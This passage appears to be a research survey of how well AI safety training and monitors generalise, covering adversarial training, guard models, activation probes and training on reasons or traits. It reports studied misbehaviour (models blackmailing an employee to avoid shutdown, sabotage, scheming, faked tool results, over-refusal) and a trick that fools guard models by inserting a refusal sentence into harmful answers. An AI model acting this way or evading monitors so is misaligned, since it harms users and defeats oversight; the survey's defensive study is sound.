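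| Llama 3, original | 33 | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 0 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 1 | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts without CAT | 4 | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5, original | 27 | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 0 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
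| MixAT | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT is far ahead in the "any attack" column, but that column mostly repeats the one for generated prompts. Those prompts are OOD for CAT, LAT and MixAT but close to ID for DAT, which trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. Plain requests are close to ID for all the trained models, and this version of MixAT also trained on optimised text. Random character changes are OOD for every model. Hu and colleagues mention past-tense and translated requests as their motivation, but this comparison includes neither.

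DAT's advantage mostly disappears on attacks it did not train on. For Llama 3, attack success rates on the four other tests add up to 17 points for CAT, 10 for MixAT and 18 for DAT. DAT and CAT answered the same share of harmless prompts, so their 56-point difference on generated prompts is more likely due to the training data than to DAT being stricter. As with CLIP, a baseline that included a score on similar data would account for most of the gain. With Qwen2.5, DAT did beat CAT on several unfamiliar attacks, but it also refused more harmless prompts.

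DAT had little effect on general knowledge. Llama 3's score on a broad multiple-choice test stayed at 64%, and Qwen2.5's fell from 79% to 77%. The effect on over-refusal was much larger. The share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell by 20 percentage points for Llama 3 and 28 for Qwen2.5. When Hu and colleagues weakened the training, Llama 3's compliance returned close to its original level, but DAT was then only about as robust to generated prompts as the earlier methods. These compliance rates also depend on the set-up. Yu and colleagues measured 97% compliance for the same original Llama 3 model on part of XSTest, compared with 66% in Hu and colleagues' tests.

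### R2D2 from checkpoint to checkpoint

Testing a single finished model cannot show whether adversarial training improved its judgement or just made it stricter. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Mistral-7B through 500 steps of R2D2 adversarial training and compared it with a run fine-tuned on the same general conversations without the adversarial part. They tested every checkpoint on one fixed set of attacks, and also generated new attacks against some of the R2D2 checkpoints.

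The d′ column is a new calculation from their rates for the fixed attacks and their over-refusal rates on XSTest. d′ is undefined for a model that refuses everything.

| Training and step | Fixed attacks | New attacks | Over-refusal | At least partly helpful on harmless prompts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |
| R2D2, 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 63% | 1.4 |
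| R2D2, 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 87% | 1.4 |
| Ordinary, 5 | 64.0% | – | 28.4% | 75% | 0.2 |
| Ordinary, 50 | 50.5% | – | 6.4% | 93% | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, 250 | 58.8% | – | 7.6% | 98% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary, 500 | 57.8% | – | 7.6% | 100% | 1.2 |

At step 50, the R2D2 model blocks every attack but doesn't help with any request. Between steps 250 and 500, it becomes much more helpful, but the fixed attacks start working again. d′ stays at 1.4 over those steps, so the model is moving along a trade-off between refusing too much and refusing too little.

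R2D2 doesn't clearly improve on the trade-off that ordinary fine-tuning produced, either. From step 50 onwards, the ordinary run has a d′ of 1.2 to 1.5. If one of those checkpoints became strict enough to refuse 22.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, that range would predict an attack success rate of 22% to 32%, which includes R2D2's 25%. R2D2 does look much better than the ordinary checkpoint at step 5, which has similar over-refusal and a 64% attack success rate, but that checkpoint had received only five updates and gave empty or nonsensical answers to a tenth of the harmless prompts. These results come from one run of each kind on one model, and d′ depends on the same bell-curve assumption as before.

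At step 250, the new attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time and the old ones 3.5%, so results from a fixed set of attacks can be very misleading. Lan and colleagues did not generate new attacks against the ordinary run, so their results do not show whether R2D2 helps against an attacker who adapts to the model.

One edit did seem to improve the trade-off between robustness and over-refusal. Removing a single direction from the activations of the step-500 model cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25% to 0.3% and raised over-refusal from 22.8% to 36.4%, which brings d′ up to 3.1. However, the share of harmless prompts that got at least some help fell from 87% to 72%. The attacks had also been optimised against an unedited model, so changing the activations may simply have broken them. Only new attacks on the edited model could rule that out.

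## Fine-tuned monitors

Researchers can control strictness more easily in monitors than in chatbots, because they can set every monitor to the same false positive rate. A guard model's output layer turns the model's activations at the end of a conversation into p, the probability that the conversation is unsafe. Training reduces −log p on conversations labelled unsafe and −log(1 − p) on conversations labelled safe.

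Feng and colleagues then score 2,160 new safe conversations from the same source as the training data and set the threshold so that 1% of them, about 22, score above it. With a sample that size, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

### Seven failures left out of training

Few tests can be relied on to differ from the data that commercial guard models were trained on, so Feng and colleagues train their own guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), comes with a training set of 85,164 labelled conversations. The prompts come from an older public collection. A language model wrote answers at various intended levels of harm, and a second model rated how harmful each answer was.

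The training set leaves out seven kinds of failure, which serve as the OOD tests. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for a guard model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The last column adds two OOD detectors, explained below.

| Test | What the assistant does | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations (ID) | Gives a harmful answer | 90.8% | 91.1% |
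| Controlling behaviour | Steers users into choices that harm them | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of being truthful | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and hides it | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly emails out the user's data, for example | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed tool call worked, for example | 0.6% | 0.7% |
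| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven OOD tests | | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The paper gives the two averages as 38.8% and 45.7%, but those figures include the in-distribution test. The averages in the table are recalculated from the published rates.

Recall is highest on the tests that most resemble the training data. The tests of controlling behaviour, sycophancy and scheming use prompts from the same distribution as the training set, and only the answers are unusual. Some examples of controlling behaviour may also have remained in the training data. A language model used to search samples of the training set for each excluded failure flagged controlling behaviour in 7.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% to 2.9% for the others. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the language model.

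The near-zero scores on tool use have a different cause. Every tool call in the training data succeeds and is labeled "safe", so the guard model apparently learned to treat tool calls as safe.

### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a conversation differs from the training data, whether or not it is harmful. Feng and colleagues' first detector uses *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. They fine-tune a model on safe training conversations, then average its per-token perplexity over each new conversation. This works well for sycophancy, where flattering words appear throughout the answer. A false claim that a tool call succeeded changes only a few words, so it hardly affects the average.

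The second detector uses the guard model's activations at the last token. Feng and colleagues calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these activations over safe training conversations. For a new conversation with activations h, the *Mahalanobis distance* is

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

This is the number of standard deviations from the mean when there is a single activation. With many activations, a small departure from the mean produces a large value if the training conversations barely vary in that direction.

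The combined monitor's score is a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score.

Feng and colleagues use the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on the familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate, and they choose it without any OOD data. ID recall is 90.8% without the detectors and 91.1% with them, so the result is close to a comparison at equal ID score. Average OOD recall rises by 8 points, which looks like effective robustness.

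However, the false positive rate is fixed at 1% only on familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the monitor with both detectors flagged 97.8%. The rate was 10.9% with perplexity alone and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance alone. The monitor with both detectors flags harmless Swahili more often than it flags any of the seven failures.

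MOOD tests harmless but unfamiliar conversations only with Swahili. The detectors raised recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 70.0%, but many of those jailbreaks use ciphers or odd formatting. Nobody measured how often the monitor flags harmless messages written the same way, so the 8-point gain could come from flagging anything unusual more often.

False alarms of a known kind are easy to reduce. When the team added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector, its false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, still well above the planned 1%, and its average recall stayed the same. An invented example shows why so few conversations can matter. Suppose one activation averages 0 over 40,000 training conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and is 1 for Swahili. A Swahili conversation is then 100 standard deviations away. Adding 20 Swahili conversations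 raises the standard deviation to about 0.024, which cuts the distance to about 41. An operator can add examples of each kind of harmless conversation that causes false alarms, but only after noticing that it does.

Feng and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five guard models and took the highest score. Differences among the scores might have revealed unfamiliar conversations, but the scores were too similar, and average OOD recall fell slightly.

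### Do larger monitors rise above the trend?

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six base models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All six guard models had the same training data and the same ID and OOD tests, so they come closer than most published results to providing a baseline trend. The following line is a new fit to the published recall rates, with OOD recall averaged over the seven failures:

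logit(OOD) = −2.63 + 0.78 × logit(ID).

R² is 0.88. The surpluses in the table are in percentage points above this line.

| Base model | Guard ID | Guard OOD | Surplus | ID with detectors | OOD with detectors | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9% | 21.5% | +0.8 | 84.2% | 29.9% | +8.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% | 21.4% | −2.2 | 86.7% | 27.4% | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 24.0% | −1.1 | 88.5% | 31.7% | +5.7 |
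| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 28.5% | +2.3 | 88.8% | 37.0% | +10.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 31.3% | +1.4 | 91.1% | 39.2% | +8.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6% | 32.9% | −1.1 | 92.6% | 33.3% | −0.6 |

Larger guard models catch more unfamiliar failures, but no more than their in-distribution recall predicts. All six are within 2.3 points of the trend line. If the line continued, a guard model that caught 95% of familiar unsafe conversations would catch only about 42% of unfamiliar ones. In the image research, larger classifiers also moved along the trend line.

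The slope estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six models in two families, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. The average also hides differences between types of failure. Recall on insecure code was 0.0% at every size. On scheming, the smallest Qwen guard model caught 35.8% and the largest only 24.8%.

The detectors raised five of the six monitors by 6 to 8 points relative to the line. The exception was Gemma 2 27B, probably because the rule for choosing λ allowed only a very small weight. With detectors, the smallest Qwen monitor caught slightly more unfamiliar failures than a guard model about 20 times its size did without them. Feng and colleagues report false alarms on Swahili only for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, so the other surpluses may also depend on strictness.

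### More kinds of failure in the training data

Developers of commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains. To measure how much this helps, Feng and colleagues moved some of the OOD tests into the training data. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because some of the failures are similar. Training on missing tools, for instance, helps with hidden tool calls.

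They therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. For the "union", they trained a separate monitor on each of the six other failures and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single monitor on all six failures together. Both methods can benefit if the tested failure resembles one of the others, so if the all-but-one monitor does better, it probably learned something from the combination that it could not have learned from any one failure alone.

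With Gemma 2 9B, the single monitor caught 81.6% of scheming and 40.7% of hidden tool calls, while the union caught 58.4% and 23.5%. The single monitor did slightly worse on sycophancy and controlling behaviour, and 7 points worse on jailbreaks. Detection of scheming improved with all six base models, but detection of jailbreaks got worse with five. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some failures but not reliably.

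The comparison favours the union, though, because each of its six monitors can flag a different 1% of familiar harmless conversations, for a total of up to 6%. A fair test would tighten their thresholds until the union flagged 1%, which would make the single monitor look better by comparison. Even without this adjustment, the single monitor's average recall across the seven failures was 51.8%, compared with 47.0% for the union and 31.3% for the original guard model. Its gain over the guard model is larger than the gain from the OOD detectors, although the extra data also made each test more familiar.

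*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used training data in more varied formats. It presented 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, long conversations, records of an agent's actions, and exchanges between several agents. It then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. The training brought the model's representations of the same case in different formats closer together and penalised misplaced confidence, especially overconfidence.

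On eight ordinary tests of prompts and answers, the average F1 score fell by only 0.35 points. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are really unsafe. On three benchmarks with agent records or custom safety policies, average F1 rose from 23.6 to 68.7, a gain the ordinary scores did not predict.

Most of the gain came from the data. When Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same data without the two special parts of the training, its average F1 on the three benchmarks was 55.7, so the data accounts for 32 points of the improvement and the training method for the other 13.

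A monitor can also raise its F1 score by flagging more cases. If half the cases in a test are unsafe, a monitor that flags everything scores 66.7, about what the new model scored on two of the three benchmarks. Recall at a fixed false positive rate would better show whether the new model had learned to recognise harm in the new formats.

### Shortcuts

Training data can also teach a guard model to rely on a clue that has little to do with harm. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal is such a clue in data for guard models that judge chatbot answers. One widely used training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless. In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. A guard model trained on such data could learn that any answer containing a refusal is safe.

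To test this, the researchers inserted a refusal sentence, such as "I cannot fulfill your request," into harmful answers without otherwise changing them. At least one of three refusal sentences, placed at the start, changed the verdict of the guard model WildGuard-7B from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the answers. Three control sentences without a refusal, such as a fact about Paris, changed the verdict for only 0.7%. The fragment "fulfill your request" had no effect, "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, and the whole sentence changed 21.4%.

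This problem did not show up in ordinary scores. WildGuard-7B caught 67% of the unmodified harmful answers, and a guard model trained on Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe answers, caught 71%. Only about 30% of the harmful answers stayed flagged by WildGuard-7B no matter which refusal sentence the researchers added, compared with about 66% for the Aegis2 model. Differences in training data probably explain much of this gap, but the models also differ in other ways.

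Smaller guard models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, by an average of 6 to 7 points. Suppressing a few of a model's internal components weakened the shortcut without retraining. Across seven guard models, this cut the average share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The researchers chose the components using refusals at the start of an answer, but the fix also worked for refusals elsewhere and on a second dataset.

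Blunt wording can also be a shortcut for detecting harmful requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 55% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 26% of those it answered, where a monitor is most needed.

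Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different data mixtures, resetting its threshold each time to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The second column below shows recall on new indirect requests that Gemma answers. The third covers 24 benchmarks absent from the training data, and the last shows false alarms on XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Training data | Indirect requests | 24 unseen benchmarks | XSTest false alarms |
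|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.8% | 44.2% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2% | 46.1% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 97.8% | 64.0% | 11.2% |
| The same, with harmless prompts also in three versions | 88.9% | 55.3% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus 1,350 harmless OR-Bench prompts | 91.4% | 44.1% | 8.3% |

Each training mixture taught the model something about style as well as harm. When the only indirectly worded prompts in training were harmful, the model flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in all three versions reduced this to 1.1%. OR-Bench prompts are harmless but often indirect and close to a harmful subject. Training on them lowered recall on requests that use persuasion from 36.1% to 3.5%, apparently because the model learned to treat that style as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

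The models in the last two rows have nearly equal ID scores. They differ by 2.5 points on indirect requests, which is well within sampling error for a 105-item test, but by 11 points on the unseen benchmarks. The model with better OOD recall had only slightly more false alarms on XSTest. This is good evidence that the choice of harmless examples can affect effective robustness, though it comes from fine-tuning a single guard model on English requests. Karne reports that the results also hold for Llama Guard 3.

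*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) had already found shortcuts of this kind in reward models, which judge which of two answers is better. It tested them under 69 distribution shifts. A model based on LLaMA-30B and trained on Python problems could judge answers about American history well. This doesn't show that it had learned to recognise when an answer follows the instructions, because reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred an answer that broke the instructions if the prompt offered $100 for doing so. Larger models did better on large shifts, but not on shifts designed to expose a shortcut.

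Clymer and colleagues also compared training methods on the 15 hardest shifts. They measured each method's gain in OOD accuracy over the model before training, divided by the accuracy the model could reach when trained on the target data. LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, had the highest ID accuracy (94%) but an OOD gain of only 4%. A method that finds a direction in the model's existing activations had 86% ID accuracy and an OOD gain of 12%.

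Feature distortion could explain that result, since the second method leaves the pretrained features alone, but preserving the features is not enough by itself. Prompt tuning also preserves them, because it learns only a sequence of numbers to place before the input, and it had 84% ID accuracy and an OOD gain of −1%. Another method based on existing activations had the same ID accuracy and an OOD gain of 9%.

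### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it monitors. It takes far less compute to run than a guard model because the monitored model has already computed those activations. However, probes often have almost perfect in-distribution scores that poorly predict their out-of-distribution scores.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and other attacks. Fomin measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, probes on four language models had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999. When Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, for each dataset in turn, the overall AUCs were between 0.829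 and 0.920.

Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight and removing the directions that identify a dataset. These changed average OOD accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Methods designed to make image classifiers robust were similarly disappointing on natural distribution shifts.

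*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) got a larger improvement by adding an instruction to classify the prompt and reading the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUC on left-out datasets by up to about 4 points, and AUC rose in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The gain was smallest for Qwen, whose probes already scored close to the maximum. These are gains in relative robustness, since the study didn't match probes on in-distribution scores.

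Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) test effective robustness more clearly in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on mostly short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the probes on harmful requests placed in or around large amounts of computer code. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
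|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention-weighted probe and the probe designed by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for improving algorithms, missed about the same share of attacks in short inputs. In long inputs, the attention-weighted probe missed 87.9% of attacks and the AlphaEvolve probe missed 4.8%. Neither was trained on long inputs, so the gap comes from their designs.

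Averaging scores over the whole input explains much of the failure. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. The request averages +5 on its own, but if it is surrounded by a million other tokens, the average falls to about −1 and the probe classifies the input as harmless. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens would still score the input +5.

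Taking a maximum can also make a probe too strict, because a longer input has more chances to trigger a false alarm. One such design missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The better designs avoid this, so strictness doesn't explain their results. On long inputs, d′, which measures how well a probe separates attacks from harmless inputs regardless of its threshold, is about 3.8 for AlphaEvolve's design and 0.2 for the plain average. Training on long inputs worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

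The ten-token probe's advantage was mostly limited to long inputs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, this probe missed 42% of them and the attention-weighted probe missed 43%. On a collection of existing jailbreaks, both missed 2.4%. Kramár and colleagues found no design that was best under every shift. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether its own probes would work on other deployed systems.

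## Training on reasons, character and broad traits

Refusal training shows a model what to do without necessarily teaching it why. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried training models on the reasons for good behaviour, on descriptions of a good character, and on broad traits such as honesty. They hope a model that learns these reasons or traits will behave well in situations its training didn't cover.

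Much of the evidence comes from tests of *agentic misalignment*, in which a model using tools chooses a harmful action. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email reads that it will soon be shut down and that the employee in charge of the shutdown is having an affair, and some models blackmail the employee.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues used three tests of this kind, which they call honeypots because each offers the model an easy way to do wrong. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time on average.

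The team first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. In one training scenario, an AI that assesses damaged boats could sabotage a rival system before the two were compared. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%.

The next dataset had similar scenarios but better answers. The team generated them with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about uncertainty, and to argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The new answers more often explained why the harmful action would be wrong, instead of just not taking it. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

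In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs but declines to set the limit, because that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
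|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Honeypots, answers with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The advice set matched the best honeypot result with 28 times less data. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either size of honeypot set.

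### A nearly matched pair

The model trained on 85 million tokens of honeypots and the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice score about the same on the honeypot tests. If those tests serve as the in-distribution test, the advice model's better result on the audit is a difference in effective robustness. This is stronger evidence of effective robustness than a fall in misbehaviour from 22% to 1%, which could come from practice on similar scenarios.

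However, the honeypot tests are in-distribution for only one of the two models, the same problem that Shi and colleagues found with CLIP. A baseline that also included a score on new advice questions might explain much of the difference.

The advice data were also closer to the tests than they appear. The team generated them by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, in which a model takes extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking for relevant principles. In the resulting conversations, users could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. In the honeypots, the AI itself faces the same temptation.

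Scores this close to zero are also hard to match, since 0.5% and 2% are as far apart on the logit scale as 50% and 80%. The comparison uses only one starting model, and Anthropic built both the tests and the audit.

Anthropic's commercial models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental pair is better evidence.

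### What rewriting the answers changed

Most of the benefit of the advice data came from one late step. After Claude drafted an answer, a new instance of Claude compared it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of 1%. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

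The users' dilemmas therefore did little by themselves. The result fits the view that reasons matter, but rewriting an answer can also change its tone, length and level of detail, and even small differences in style can affect how a model behaves after training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, a 2026 paper on training agents, fine-tuned a model on records of harmless tool use written by either Gemini or Claude, with identical instructions and tasks. The model leaked confidential information in 15.5% of tests after training on Gemini's records and 11.0% after training on Claude's, compared with 4.6% for the baseline. Claude wrote both versions of the advice data, so they don't differ in which model wrote them, but a draft and its revision can still differ in style.

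### Documents and stories about good AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that contain no example conversations. Claude wrote these documents, which included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The team then fine-tuned the models on a small set of general conversations.

Training on documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They described what the AI was thinking and feeling, including how it set boundaries or stayed calm under pressure. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour on the honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories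 about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the team compared several document-trained models on factual questions about the constitution, open-ended questions about the model's values, and the blackmail test. Scores on all three rose together, and larger sets of documents continued to help up to 350 million tokens. The questions about the constitution are closer to these models' training data than the blackmail test is, so the results look like movement along a trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. Since every model had trained on documents, the trend can't show whether documents produce better behaviour than another method would at the same in-distribution score.

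The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. This is encouraging because developers usually do much more training after this stage. But the team does not expect these methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards it. *Shallow Beliefs*, a 2026 paper on that problem, reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

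### The same examples, different lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training on documents changes what a model learns from later examples, in *Model Spec Midtraining*. After pretraining but before fine-tuning on example conversations, their method trains a model on synthetic documents about its model spec, which is the developer's written description of how the model should behave.

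In a deliberately simple experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese statements fitted both values, so the documents determined which one each copy applied to other topics.

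They then wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, whereas the tests put the model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced. These are the average rates of misaligned actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
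|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither documents nor example conversations did nearly as well alone. However, the documents discussed the motives that the tests are meant to provoke, which made the tests more familiar to the models trained on them. The comparison also matches the models on fine-tuning data instead of on their scores for new conversations of the same kind. The gain in relative robustness is large, but it's therefore unclear how much of it a higher in-distribution score would explain.

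The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer example conversations to reach a given rate of misbehaviour. But when Qwen3 trained on up to 80,000 examples with written-out reasoning, its rate came close to zero even without the documents. At that point the test is too easy to show which model is more robust, so a harder test is needed to find out whether the documents still help.

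Li and colleagues also compared different specs with the same five basic rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added many detailed subrules, which together were about as long as the explanations. Both additions reduced misaligned actions, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the model understanding why a rule exists. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the basic rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

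### Rewarding broad traits

OpenAI's experiment used rewards instead of documents. Jagadeesh and colleagues defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and care about what could go wrong. They generated conversations that tested these traits in twelve subjects, from medicine to creative writing. In one, a user has 50 minutes before an important visit and wants to brighten the status lights on 620 warehouse robots, which would take a firmware update. A good response is to look for a workaround or update only a few robots, with a way to undo the change.

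The team replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They also trained a baseline model with the same amount of computation on ordinary data alone. On new conversations from the same source, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

The team then ran 53 other tests of deception, reward hacking, health advice and related behaviour. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used data from real users, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37.

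Several controls make the result more convincing:

- **Health only.** A model whose 5% consisted entirely of health conversations beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points over all 19. When coding tasks were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.
- **No health or science.** A model trained without these subjects still improved on tests of physical and mental health advice.
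- **A different reward.** A model that trained on the same conversations, but with rewards for general helpfulness and following instructions, showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven.

The health-only model is the best evidence that the training affected behavior beyond familiar situations, because giving careful medical advice has little in common with not cheating when writing code. The comparison with a different reward shows that the conversations alone weren't enough.

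Refusals explain part of the gain. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only answers where neither model refused. The average gain over 20 tests was still 11 points, but seven of those tests measured the trained traits. Based on the published scores, the average gain was 20 points on those seven and 6 points on the other thirteen. Scores on two tests of deception and one of scheming changed by only −0.3 to +1.1 points. More frequent refusals could therefore account for most of the improvement on these three tests when refusals are included, although refusing is sometimes the right response.

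### What a baseline trend would add

All these gains are in relative robustness. A baseline trend would show whether any method that raises the trait score from 0.406 to 0.607 would bring the same gains elsewhere.

Some of the data needed to fit a trend already exist. In OpenAI's study of 13 models, the trait score correlated at 0.84 with one test of deception but only 0.25 with the average alignment test. A line fitted to the deception test would leave about half of the original spread, and lines for most other tests would be nearly useless. Comparing saved copies from the two training runs might work better. If the trait-trained model passed the baseline's final ID score of 0.406 on its way to 0.607, the copy saved at that point could be compared with the finished baseline at equal ID score.

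Any trend would also have to account for capability, because the trait-trained model scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test. Better reasoning may have contributed to some of the alignment scores.

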